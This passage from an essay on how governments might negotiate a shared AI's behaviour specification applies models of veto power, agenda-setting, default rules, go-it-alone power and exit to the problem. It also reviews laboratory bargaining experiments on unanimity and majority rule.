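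Weighted votes can remove a member's risk of exclusion. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, no coalition could leave out the United States. A smaller member with a strong national program would not have this protection.

### Going ahead without the others

In the models so far, a state that leaves affects the others only by withdrawing its contribution, but its exit may also change the conditions they face. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber built a theory of international institutions on this point in *Ruling the world* (2000). He asks why states stay in arrangements that make them worse off than they were before, and answers that the winners have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they would gain from the arrangement even if the losers opted out.

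Suppose a state's position is worth 50 before any group of states has built an advanced AI together. If a group of leading states builds one without it, its companies lose business, its security suffers, and its position falls to 30. The leaders then offer it membership on terms worth 40. Joining is voluntary and rational, but it leaves the state worse off than at the start. A veto over the joint text would not have prevented this loss, because the leaders could proceed without the state's consent. Gruber applies this argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

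Go-it-alone power can overturn the prediction of a lowest common denominator. In the earlier example of five states negotiating a clause on government critics, State 2 accepts nothing above 4 if the reversion point is 0 and nobody can leave. Suppose State 9 could build its own AI, set it at 9, and spread it around the world, but dislikes the expense as much as a text three points from its ideal. It will then refuse any text below 6. State 2's alternative to a joint text is now an AI set at 9, so it prefers any text below 9. All five states will accept a text between 6 and 9, and State 2's old limit of 4 no longer applies.

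If State 2 is the one with the fallback, its exit threat pushes the text in the opposite direction. If it could run its own AI at 2, with a loss equivalent to one point, it would refuse anything above 3. The other four could go as far as 8 without it, so they would give in only if they badly needed what State 2 brings to the project. The result would then look like an ordinary lowest common denominator, so the clearest evidence of a tilt would be a text that went further than its most reluctant signatory wanted because a more ambitious state was ready to leave.

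Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, reaches a similar conclusion about the UN Security Council. In his model, a superpower that can act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, can win agreements that other members would otherwise veto. These agreements usually fall short of the superpower's ideal point, just as State 9 in the five-state example would settle for a 6 to avoid the drawbacks of going alone. A post on the political science site Good Authority, *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013), applied the argument to the plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, which the United States and Russia agreed on before taking it to the Council.

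Voeten also warns that if the other members are unsure whether the superpower would act alone, they may resist its demands in the mistaken belief that it is bluffing. It may then act alone, an outcome everyone would have preferred to avoid. This could be a serious problem for a joint project, because governments would struggle to judge each other's largely secret AI programs.

The argument applies to a behavior specification to the extent that one state's AI affects the others. A government can keep a foreign chatbot off its networks and give its police a domestic one. If State 2 did that, State 9's threat would have little force on the clause about critics. But State 2 could not so easily protect itself from a foreign AI that outcompeted its industries or found weaknesses in its power grid. States able to proceed alone should therefore have more influence over clauses on cyberattacks, weapons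 and economic competition than over clauses on how an AI treats a government's own citizens.

Weaker states might also join forces instead of accepting the leaders' terms, a response international relations scholars call balancing. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber for explaining why states join institutions even when balance-of-power reasoning suggests they shouldn't. But he disputes Gruber's explanations for why balancing has declined and why institutions have grown in number and strength. The dispute matters here because go-it-alone power is greatest when those left behind have no alternative. If several middle powers could build a respectable AI together, the leaders would have to offer them more. MacAskill's suggestion that democracies threaten to build their own "Airbus" for AI is a proposal of this kind.

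Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, argues that even dominant founders often leave terms flexible so that later opponents can soften or reinterpret them instead of mounting a challenge. Those opponents might one day include the founders' own successors at home. His main example is the European Monetary System, whose rules allowed governments to realign their exchange rates periodically. By this logic, a state that had won a specification tilted in its favor might still leave generous room for interpretation so that the losing states stay in the agreement.

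### Staying after a lost vote

An outvoted state could also leave, or stop cooperating, after the project had begun. In Maggi and Morelli's two-member example, a member loses 0.2 when it goes along with a joint action it opposes. Suppose that one vote is enough to approve an action, and that each member has an even chance of being in favor each time. A quarter of the time both favor acting, and each gains 0.5. Half the time they disagree, and their average gain is 0.15. The rest of the time neither wants to act. Cooperation is therefore worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each member. A member that refuses to go along saves 0.2 now but gives up an average of 0.2 on every later decision, so it will comply only if it values the next decision at least half as much as the current one.

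This assumes that a defector ends up with nothing. If it had a fallback worth 0.1 per decision, it would lose only 0.1 on each later decision by defecting, and it would comply only if it valued the next decision at least two-thirds as much as the current one. With a fallback worth 0.2 or more, it would defect however patient it was. A strong national program therefore makes it harder for a state to promise credibly that it will respect the votes it loses.

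Maggi and Morelli find that moving from the most efficient majority to a larger one does not improve compliance, because an outvoted member is just as tempted to defect. Only unanimity removes the temptation, since nobody is ever outvoted.

They also find that majority rule is easier to sustain among members with similar preferences. Such members gain more from cooperating, so they have more to lose by defecting, even though they can also reach unanimity more easily. Frequent decisions also make majority rule easier to sustain. States that revised a specification several times a year might be readier to accept a defeat than states that voted once a decade, because their next chance to win would come sooner.

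Where an action works without everyone's participation, Maggi and Morelli allow a "coalition of the willing" to go ahead alone. They assume that this brings little or no benefit or harm to those who stay out. That is the main difference from Gruber's account, in which the harm to outsiders leads them to join.

### One AI serving several governments

If the states reach agreement, the AI has to weigh their wishes against each other, and the right weights may change over time. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an AI that acts for several "principals", which could be people, companies or states. It starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the principals have the same beliefs about the world, any Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one where no principal can do better without another doing worse, maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Bargaining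 would settle the weights, and the AI would keep them.

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can waste value when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen yet. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 90% of 30, or 27. No fixed weights can achieve this, because the robot always halves the cake when the weights are roughly equal and always gives the whole cake to the same person when they are very unequal.

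In general, the AI multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the AI has since observed. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), contains the same result. Suppose two states start with equal weights. One thinks there is an 80% chance that cyberattacks will fall in the first year, and the other thinks 40%. If attacks fall, the weights become two-thirds and one-third. If attacks fall again the next year, after the same forecasts, the weights become 80% and 20%. If the two states had made identical forecasts, the weights would not have changed.

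Both states can welcome this arrangement at the start, because each expects its own forecasts to be right. But Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after events have settled their bets. Once Bob sees a red cake, he would rather have half of it than honor the deal. If both he and Alice could insist on half then, the arrangement would again be worth 20 to each of them. Similarly, a state with a strong fallback could stay while its forecasts held up and its weight grew, and leave when they failed, so the others would be unwise to make the bet.

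The theorem is far from current practice, in which companies write behavior specifications as rules and descriptions, not as weighted sums of utilities. It also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs, but governments would hide some of theirs. And it leaves out any control the principals exert after the AI exists, although governments would certainly keep intervening.

Critch's main motive was to prevent a race. If two nations cannot agree on how a shared AI should behave, each may prefer to build its own, and the competition would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. Under the formula, a race that lowered every state's disagreement value by the same amount would not change how they divided the benefits of a deal, but it could make a deal possible. Three states with disagreement values of 30, 40 and 50 cannot agree on how to divide 100, because those values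 total 120. If a race would lower each value by 10, the total falls to 90, which leaves a surplus of 10 to share.

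## Who writes the draft, and what applies if no text is agreed

The veto-player model predicts a range of texts that could pass. That range depends on the reversion point (what applies if states agree on no text), and the choice within it depends partly on who writes the draft, so states would have good reason to argue over both.

### A take-it-or-leave-it draft

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models a community voting on a public budget. A "setter", such as a school superintendent, has the sole right to propose a figure. Voters can accept or reject it but not amend it. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. The setter works out which figures enough voters prefer to the fallback, then proposes the one it likes best.

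Suppose State 9 has both this power and a vote on the clause about government critics in the five-state example. The table shows roughly what text it would get. In some cases it would have to stop just short of the figure shown, so that the last state whose vote it needs has a reason to vote yes.

| Reversion point | Unanimity | Four of five | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | No change | 5 | 9 |
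| 5 | No change | No change | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a reversion point of 0 and a three-of-five majority, State 9 gets what it wants, because States 6 and 7 think 9 is too firm but like 0 even less. If the reversion point is 5, State 6 accepts nothing above 7, so State 9 can get only about 7. A worse reversion point strengthens the drafter because the voters it needs have more to lose by refusing.

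Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge as expensively as possible. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can spend. If the bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a replacement that every voter considers too expensive. They also proposed a test using school budgets in Oregon, where boards needed voters' approval to exceed a legal maximum. That maximum was based on the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% a year. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should have higher budgets decades later, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback.

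A veto limits what the drafter can gain. If the reversion point were 0 and State 2 wrote the draft, it would propose 2, and all five states would accept. Replacing State 9 with State 2 as drafter therefore moves the text from 4 to 2 under unanimity, but from 9 to 2 under a simple majority.

Open amendment also limits the drafter. Under a simple majority, amendments bring the text back to 6, whoever wrote the first version. Under unanimity, the right to propose amendments limits the drafter less, because any state that prefers the draft can block an amendment.

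### Several drafts in a row

Real drafters can usually propose another version. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, modeled a drafter who makes a series of proposals, each of which becomes the new default if it passes. The voters are far-sighted, and the drafter cannot commit in advance to later proposals. The drafter still gets its favorite outcome from any starting point if there are enough rounds and if, for every other outcome, there is some change that both the drafter and a majority would prefer.

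This condition fails when members negotiate a single clause whose options lie on one scale. If the reversion point is 5, State 9 can raise the text to 7 by majority vote, but no majority will then vote to raise it further. The condition almost always holds when members negotiate three or more issues together, and it always holds when the drafter can offer side payments and no voter has a veto.

Suppose a drafter and three voters are dividing 90 units. A proposal needs the support of two voters to pass. If none passes, the default gives each voter 30 and the drafter nothing.

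1. The drafter offers A and B slightly more than 30 each and C nothing. It keeps almost 30.
2. C now has nothing, so its vote is cheap. The drafter gives C a token amount, keeps A at slightly more than 30, and cuts B to nothing.
3. B and C now have almost nothing, so both accept a little more. The drafter cuts A to nothing and keeps nearly all of the 90.

The voters can foresee this, but resistance does not help them. If they reject the first offer, the two remaining rounds are enough to leave two of the three with almost nothing. Those two would rather accept the first offer and end up with slightly more. If each voter had a veto, all three would keep their 30.

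This may matter for MacAskill's plan if every share votes, because only the United States would then have a veto of its own. If it also wrote the drafts and could offer chips or money in return for votes, it would resemble the drafter in the model. Its partners could protect themselves by forming a bloc large enough to have a veto. To keep the bloc together, they would have to turn down separate offers, which the three voters in the model fail to do.

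Deadlines help the drafter. Ali and colleagues point out that the drafter has far less power in models where members can reopen the question forever. A drafter does best with a moderate number of rounds followed by a fixed end, so it has an incentive to invent a deadline if there isn't one.

### Drafting power in practice

The UN Security Council's five permanent members have equal vetoes, but they do very unequal amounts of drafting. The "penholder" on a subject is the member that drafts texts and leads the negotiations. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) finds that France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold or share the pen on 34 of 45 active agenda items. The three also wrote or co-wrote 37 of the 44 resolutions adopted in 2025. China does not appear to have been a penholder on any subject until 2025, when it took over that role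 for Afghanistan.

Penholders behave in two ways that fit the models. They have often agreed on a first draft with China and Russia before showing it to the ten elected members, which makes sense if the drafter's main problem is avoiding another member's veto. They also influence the timetable. Some dislike long negotiations because they give others time to raise difficult issues, and China and Russia have accused penholders of imposing artificial deadlines.

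A resolution on Ukraine in February 2025 was close to a take-it-or-leave-it draft. The United States wrote it alone, and it neither reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty nor mentioned Russia's full-scale invasion. All five European members disliked these omissions but abstained, including France and the United Kingdom, which could have vetoed the text. It passed with ten votes.

However, any member can put forward a rival draft. Russia often does, but its drafts usually fail to win enough votes. When China and Pakistan circulated a text on Afghanistan in early 2025, South Korea and the United States produced their own the next day, and China, as that month's president, led the work of merging the two. African members sometimes prefer to advise a penholder quietly rather than draft, because a drafter has to weaken its own demands to reach a compromise.

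Governments compete to be the penholder, which suggests that the role is valuable but does not show how far a penholder can move a text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States say that their interests largely match the Council's broader consensus. If so, other drafters might have written similar texts.

The European Commission has a stronger formal position. *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally lets the Council of member governments amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity, even where a qualified majority could adopt it. Suppose, on the five-state scale, that adoption needs four votes, amendment needs five, and the reversion point is 0. A Commission that wanted 9 could propose just under 8. States 2, 4, 6 and 7 would prefer a lower figure, but State 9 could block the amendment, and States 4, 6, 7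 and 9 would still prefer the proposal to 0.

Most Commission proposals succeed, but *Anticipating Resistance* suggests that this is weak evidence of power.

The Commission may hold back proposals that it expects governments to reject. The setter model predicts this too, since a well-informed drafter never proposes a text that will fail. Oztas and Kreppel (2022), in *Power or Luck?*, also stress the limits of the Commission's agenda-setting power. The JCMS article *European Commission’s Agenda-setting Influence* describes how the Commission's expertise and reputation as an honest broker help it judge what the Council and Parliament will accept.

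In many UN General Assembly negotiations, two neutral co-facilitators, often from different regions, write successive drafts of a single text and invite every delegation to comment. They still decide which comments to include, but they have less reason than a penholder to favor one state's position.

### Who would hold the pen in a joint project

A secretariat would resemble the Commission or a pair of co-facilitators. Smaller members might find it the most acceptable choice, but it would need to know how a change in wording affects a trained model. Unless it had its own engineers and access to the model, it would have to ask the company.

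If the leading state wrote the draft, it would probably also have the strongest veto and the best national project to fall back on. Sharing the drafting with another state might not change much. Security Council Report notes that when a permanent member and an elected member draft together, the better-resourced partner sometimes does most of the work and the other's role is largely symbolic.

The contracted AI company would probably write much of the text, even if someone else were the official drafter. It would know better than any government which rules it could train a model to follow. Delegates might examine every sentence of the main rules but overlook hundreds of worked examples and grading rubrics, which also shape the model's behavior. The company could also tell delegates that an amendment was technically impractical, and few governments could check whether that was true.

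Like Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent, the company might believe in its product and want the model to do more than most members would choose. Members could limit its influence by hiring their own technical staff and letting a majority amend the draft before the final vote. They could still veto the final text, but the company would no longer choose which text they vote on.

### An AI has no empty default

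When voters reject a school budget, the fallback can be zero. A deployed AI has no equivalent. If its specification says nothing about identifying a government's critics, the model will still help, refuse, or do something in between when a police force asks. Its training determines which, whether or not anyone intended the result. (Researchers have tested how models handle unclear clauses.)

If the members cannot agree before the first deployment, they could withhold the model. Even that would favor some states over others, because people would keep using national and commercial AIs. After deployment, the members would need a rule for what happens when they cannot agree. The main options compare as follows on the clause about critics.

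| If no new text passes | Effect on the clause | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version stays | The old number remains | States satisfied with the last bargain |
| The AI refuses | 10 | State 9, and states that need the AI least |
| The strictest national rule applies | The number in the firmest member's law | The state with that law |
| The developer decides | Hard to predict | The company, and any government with influence over it |
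| The specification expires and the AI shuts down | No service at all | States with a good national fallback project |

Keeping the previous version when no text is agreed favors any party that prefers it, because under unanimity that party can block every change. Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap. The effect of keeping the old text could also change as models improve. A clause written for a chatbot may give little guidance for an agent that can search millions of records, which would leave part of the decision to the developer.

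Refusal is the cautious choice for dangerous requests, but it also does harm. An AI that refused every disputed cybersecurity request would turn away people defending hospitals as well as attackers. States that already had their own AI for such work would suffer least, so they could hold out longest.

If the strictest member's rule applied whenever no text was agreed, one state could change the default by passing a domestic law. The effects would also vary by clause. The strictest rule on helping police identify critics might come from a state with strong privacy laws, while the strictest rule on whether the AI may criticize a government would probably come from the member with the most censorship.

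If the developer decides what applies when no text is agreed, members have to guess what it would choose. A government that trusted or regulated the developer would fear deadlock less than one that did neither, so it could ask for more in return for its vote.

Members could choose different defaults for different subjects, such as refusal for help with weapons and the previous version for ordinary advice. But they should choose the defaults before anyone is appointed to write the draft. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that an agency seeking a large budget may prefer a low fallback budget, and a drafter for a joint project would have a similar reason to want a default that the others could not tolerate.

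### Letting a text expire

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that if the previous version stays in force when no new text is agreed, even parties with very similar preferences can deadlock if they are patient enough. Each worries that a concession made now will become the default later.

Suppose States A and B each have a veto and are considering a strict rule on cybersecurity requests. A gains 1 from the rule during an emergency and loses 3 from it in a calm year, while B always likes it. If the rule lapses after each emergency, A will vote for it whenever one occurs. If it stays until both agree to remove it, A expects B to veto its removal, so A votes no even during an emergency, when both would benefit from it.

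In the 2010 version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper find that a fixed default, to which the rule returns automatically, generally leaves members better off overall. They also find that a higher supermajority requirement makes the problem worse. More states must agree, and each has more reason to guard its future position.

Romer and Rosenthal are warier of expiry, warning that laws requiring programs to restart from a zero budget can strengthen the agencies that draft the new budgets, because legislators will not let an essential program end. Dziuda and Loeper's model has no drafter with this power. Expiry seems most useful when the fixed default is tolerable and no single party controls the replacement text.

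A veto could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place, but when a rule expires unless renewed, a veto can end it. In 2023, Russia vetoed a text drafted by France and the United Arab Emirates to renew the Security Council's sanctions on Mali, and the sanctions ended. When the Council needs more time, it sometimes adopts a short extension, as it did in March 2026 when it extended the UN mission in Afghanistan for three months.

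### A baseline for AI chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a secure processor that enforces an international set of rules about which computations the chips may run. They design a default for when states cannot agree on an update to those rules. States would face the same problem with a behavior specification, although the chip rules would not tell a model how to answer a question.

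In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, the "approvers", must all sign each update, so each has a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect the rules to be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Each update lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and the chips lock if nothing replaces it.

A lock would give any approver enormous leverage. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the current rules. They reject letting a single approver do so, because a state could sign a stricter update in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers. Under a majority requirement with only three approvers, any two could still withhold an extension to extract concessions from the third.

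The threshold for an extension can matter as much as the threshold for a new text. Suppose the clause on critics is currently at 3, all five states must agree to any change, and if the text expires the AI will refuse every request, which is 10 on the scale. States 2, 4 and 6 prefer 3 to 10, so if three votes can extend the text, it stays at 3. If an extension needs four votes, States 7 and 9 can let the text expire. State 9 will then accept nothing below 8, and the other four prefer 8 to 10, so requiring one more vote for an extension moves the clause from 3 to about 8.

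Aarne and Petrie's other safeguard is a "baseline ruleset", a more restrictive set of rules to which chips return when an update expires. They compare it to a bill of rights. It would always permit small-scale computation, and might also permit models that the approvers had already confirmed to be safe. With a usable baseline, an expired update would do less damage. A state might also accept majority voting, because it could fall back on the baseline if it disliked the new rules.

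A joint project could copy this by keeping an older, well-tested model available for ordinary work while its members argued over the next specification. States would still disagree about what belonged in the baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to refuse to let a default shut them out of frontier AI research indefinitely, and they think the technology would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

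## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and exit

Most of the bargaining models predict that members who know each other's fallbacks will agree at once whenever a deal is worth making. Economists have tested this by paying students to divide money under different voting rules. The students often fail to agree on the first try, most often when the rule is unanimity and their fallbacks are unequal.

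### Three students and £20

Miller and Vanberg ran a simple version, published in 2013, in which 48 students at Oxford divided £20 in groups of three. Each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one at random whose vote would count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, which required two votes, and half under unanimity. Each student played 15 games in changing groups, and the experimenters paid out one of them.

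In theory, no first proposal should fail. A member who expects to get, on average, a third of the £18 left after a rejection should accept £6, or 30% of the original sum. A proposer should therefore offer 30% to one member and keep 70% under majority rule, or offer 30% to each of the other two and keep 40% under unanimity.

In practice, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The students also shared more equally than the theory predicts. Under unanimity, nearly all proposers asked for 31% to 40% for themselves, and almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%. Under majority rule, about half the proposals in the first game were equal three-way splits, but the students soon learned to leave somebody out. In the last ten games, more than three-quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Proposers who left somebody out offered their partner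 42% on average.

Individual students also seemed harder to satisfy under unanimity. They rejected offers of about 30%, the lowest share they should accept in theory, 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Above that level, they accepted about 90% of offers under either rule. Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that a student who votes no under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next proposal, while under unanimity nobody can be left out. Holding out gained students very little, though. In the 22 cases Miller and Vanberg could check, students turned down an average of 28% and were then offered an average of 32%. If that means 32% of the remaining £18, refusing gained them about 16 pence.

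In a follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that this extra toughness under unanimity mostly disappeared. They compared groups of three and seven, and halved the money after each failed round. Groups of three passed 88% of first proposals under majority rule and 74% under unanimity. For groups of seven, the rates were 75% and 67%. But when students in groups of three were offered less than an equal share, they were about as likely to accept under either rule (54% and 57%). In groups of seven, students accepted 75% of such offers under unanimity and 51% under majority rule. Students were tougher under unanimity only in groups of three, and only with a more generous definition of a low offer.

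The delay under unanimity came largely from having to win more votes. In groups of seven, students voted yes on other members' proposals 91% of the time under unanimity. If the other six members' votes were independent, only 57% of proposals would pass. In fact 67% passed, presumably because the votes against were concentrated on the greediest proposals. The same calculation for a proposer facing eight other members gives 47%, which shows how quickly small chances of refusal add up, though it isn't a forecast for nine states. Proposers in the larger groups were also greedier, asking for 1.54 times an equal share on average, compared with 1.16 times in groups of three.

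### Unequal fallbacks

In the closest laboratory test of exit threats, Miller and colleagues had 240 students in Bilbao divide 100 tokens in groups of three. The game followed their model, with a one-in-three chance of collapse after each failed vote. The disagreement values were 20, 20 and 20 in some games, 0, 20 and 40 in others, and 0, 0 and 60 in the rest. They always added up to 60, so a deal created a surplus of 40 tokens. Everyone knew all three values.

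With equal fallbacks, 77% of first proposals passed under majority rule but only 46% under unanimity. The most common proposal under unanimity gave the proposer 40 tokens and the others 30 each, which is almost exactly the optimal split in theory. It passed 38% of the time. Proposals that gave the proposer 34 tokens and the others 33 each passed 85% of the time, compared with 57% for a split of 36, 32 and 32.

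One reason may be that people lose less by mistakenly voting no under unanimity. Miller and colleagues estimate that a student who refused an even split of 50 tokens each between two members under majority rule gave up almost 22 tokens on average, while refusing an equal three-way split under unanimity meant giving up less than 7. By the same logic, governments that expected only a small gain from a joint specification would lose little by holding out.

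Agreement under unanimity became even harder when the fallbacks were unequal. The table compares the students' average earnings with the theory's predictions and lists the members in order of their disagreement values.

| Disagreement values | Rule | First proposals that passed | Predicted earnings | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
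| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

The prediction of immediate agreement failed in every case. In these unequal games, groups earned about 84 tokens in total under unanimity and 95 under majority rule. They would have had 60 without a deal, so they wasted about two-fifths of the possible gain under unanimity and about an eighth under majority rule.

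As predicted, members with a better fallback (a higher disagreement value) earned more under unanimity. Proposers offered them more, and they were more likely to reject an offer of a given size.

But the advantage was smaller than the theory predicts, and the earnings overstate it because they include what members received when talks collapsed. If every agreement distributed all 100 tokens, the averages imply that members with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40 got about 21, 32 and 47 tokens when they reached a deal. Members with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60 got about 21, 21 and 58. In both cases, the gap between the strongest and weakest members was therefore a little under two-thirds of what the formula predicts.

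The member with 60 tokens to fall back on did especially badly by this standard. It could have guaranteed itself 60 by refusing every proposal, yet it averaged 58.7. The others offered it an average of only 51, less than its fallback. When it made the proposal, it most often asked for 70 tokens and offered 15 to each of the others. According to the theory, the others should have accepted 9, but the offer of 15 passed only 30% of the time.

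Many of these refusals cost the students money. A student with a disagreement value of 0 who cast the only no vote lost a substantial amount on average. No version of the theory in which students care only about money can explain this. A sense of fairness probably can, and governments may have one too. Partners might refuse to make concessions to a state for having a strong national fallback project, even when conceding would leave them better off. In that case, an exit threat under unanimity would tilt the text toward that state less than the formula predicts, and would cause more deadlock.

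Under majority rule, when proposers included only one of two members with different disagreement values, they chose the one with the lower value 85% of the time. But the predicted earnings penalty for members with high disagreement values was mostly absent. With values of 0, 20 and 40, the member with the highest value earned only about two tokens less than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant only with values of 0, 0 and 60, where the member with the highest value earned 28.5 and the others 33.1. The penalty was probably small because about a third of proposals gave something to everyone, and because members included in a proposal got better offers than the theory predicts.

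The voting rule still mattered a great deal to the strongest member. When its fallback was 60, that member earned about twice as much under unanimity as under majority rule. Under majority rule, it earned far less than it would have if the talks had collapsed. A government with a strong national project would have good reason to insist on unanimity before joining.

### Having to walk out

In the Bilbao experiment, a die roll ended the talks, whether or not anyone wanted to leave. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the case in which bargainers leave only by choice. They compared predictions that treat the outside option as a disagreement value with predictions from the outside option principle, under which a threat to leave affects the deal only if it is credible.

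The principle predicted the results comparatively well. Together with the Bilbao results, this suggests that people respond, at least roughly, to the distinction between the two models. A mediocre national program that a government could start only after leaving would therefore probably gain it little in the negotiation. However, the 1989 experiment is weak evidence for a negotiation among nine governments, because the others may be free to continue without a member that leaves.

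### When only one member has a veto

Under the counting rules in MacAskill's plan that give only the United States its own veto, the project would resemble the three-member committees in *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter 2010). One member of each committee could block any decision but could not impose one. *Dissertation abstract* (Sung 2007) describes the same kind of game, in which the money at stake shrank by 50% after each failed proposal in "urgent" committees and by 5% in the others.

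Giving one member a veto slowed the committees down, reduced consensus, and made proposers considerably more powerful. The members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one. As theory predicts, that member received a larger share, no matter who made the proposal.

This looks more like a text tilted toward the veto player than a lowest common denominator. However, the students were dividing money, so the veto player always wanted a bigger share for itself, whereas a state might use its veto only to keep a clause weak.

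### Voting no without blocking

States might also disagree because they have different evidence. For example, several governments could all want to prevent cyberattacks but have run different tests of whether a proposed clause would work. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) examines how well voting rules combine such evidence.

In one experiment, 864 students in Bonn voted in groups of nine on whether a computer had chosen a blue jar or a red one. Red was the status quo. Each student first privately saw one ball from the jar, and the ball had a 70% chance of matching the jar's color. They voted without talking to each other, and everyone in the group earned more if the group was right.

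Under unanimity, a group chose blue only if all nine members voted for it. Under a rule that Bouton and colleagues call "Veto," members could vote blue, vote red, or veto, and blue won if it had a majority and nobody vetoed. The groups made the wrong choice 38.3% of the time under unanimity, compared with 12.7% under the Veto rule and 12.3% under simple majority. Giving all nine members a veto led to almost no more errors than simple majority, as long as they could also vote red without vetoing.

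Nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity were failures to leave the status quo. In a simulation that Bouton and colleagues based on the students' votes, groups in which five members had seen a blue ball and four a red one made the right choice only 4% of the time. A single red ball is weak evidence, but under unanimity a student who voted red because of it blocked the change for everyone. A strategic student with a red ball should often vote blue, because that vote matters only if the other eight have all voted blue, which suggests that blue is the right choice. Students with red balls voted blue 53% of the time, less than the 77% the theory predicts.

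The results were different when one member's evidence could settle the question. In another version, almost every ball in the blue jar was blue, so one red ball nearly proved that the jar was red. Groups chose wrongly 29.3% of the time under simple majority, compared with 10.0% under unanimity and 13.3% under the Veto rule. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. If one government's tests showed that a clause would let a model help build a biological weapon, a rule allowing that government to block the clause alone would be useful.

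States writing a specification could easily adopt this distinction by recording ordinary objections separately from vetoes. It would help most on technical questions, because a government that knows what it wants and dislikes a clause has little reason to vote no when it could veto. Governments could also share their test results, and in theory unanimity would then work as well as the Veto rule for members with the same goals. They may be reluctant to share results that reveal what their own systems can do.

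### Talking before the vote

Unlike diplomats, the students in Oxford, Bilbao and Bonn could not discuss their proposals. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity*, let committee members talk to each other. Under unanimity, talking eliminated the inefficiency that appeared when members could not communicate. Members moved toward equal shares, and the proposer lost their advantage.

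In earlier work by the same researchers, communication strengthened the proposer under majority rule because the other members competed for a place in the winning coalition. Under unanimity, nobody needs to compete for a place, so members can use the conversation to find a division that everyone will accept.

This is the best laboratory evidence against the claim that unanimity must cause delay, but it depends on discussion carrying little or no penalty. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), each second of discussion increased the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Unanimity then led to longer conversations and more frequent breakdowns than majority rule, but only when members had unequal disagreement values. When those values were equal, unanimity did no worse on either measure.

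States in a joint project would have very unequal alternatives to an agreement, and a long negotiation could put them at a disadvantage if rival developers kept releasing models in the meantime. Their position therefore seems closer to the experimental case in which talking did not solve the problem. Diplomats may be better than students at reaching agreement by talking, and they would have months instead of minutes, but they would also need to consult their governments.

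#### When waiting is worth it

Delay is wasteful only if waiting will not improve the deal. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied groups that did not know how much they could divide later. In theory, majority rule can lead such a group to settle too early, but unanimity never does.

Suppose three members can divide 100 now, or wait for a final round in which they will have either 50 or 200 with equal probability. The average is 125, so each member expects about 41.7 from waiting. Under unanimity, a proposer would have to give the other two a total of 83.3 to win their votes now. That would leave the proposer 16.7, so it waits. Under majority rule, it needs only one other vote, so it can give one member 41.7 and keep 58.3. The deal passes immediately, and the group gets 25 less than it would on average by waiting.

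The experiment supported these predictions about efficiency, but the shares under majority rule were far from those predicted. Agranov and colleagues attribute this to more equal sharing and a lower risk of exclusion than the theory assumes.

A joint project could face a similar choice if researchers were about to learn whether a certain kind of rule makes a model safer. A majority might finalize the clause too soon because its members feared losing their place in the coalition. Waiting would be much less attractive if the model were already in use and its current rule were causing harm.

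### From money to values

Deadlock could be more common over values than over money. Students dividing money can always settle on an equal split, which in Bilbao was the only division that passed reliably under unanimity when fallbacks were equal. A clause on whether an AI should help identify a government's critics has no equivalent. The midpoint between always refusing and always helping may seem wrong to both sides, and a government that considers the clause a matter of religion or basic rights may be insulted by an offer of chips in return for its agreement.

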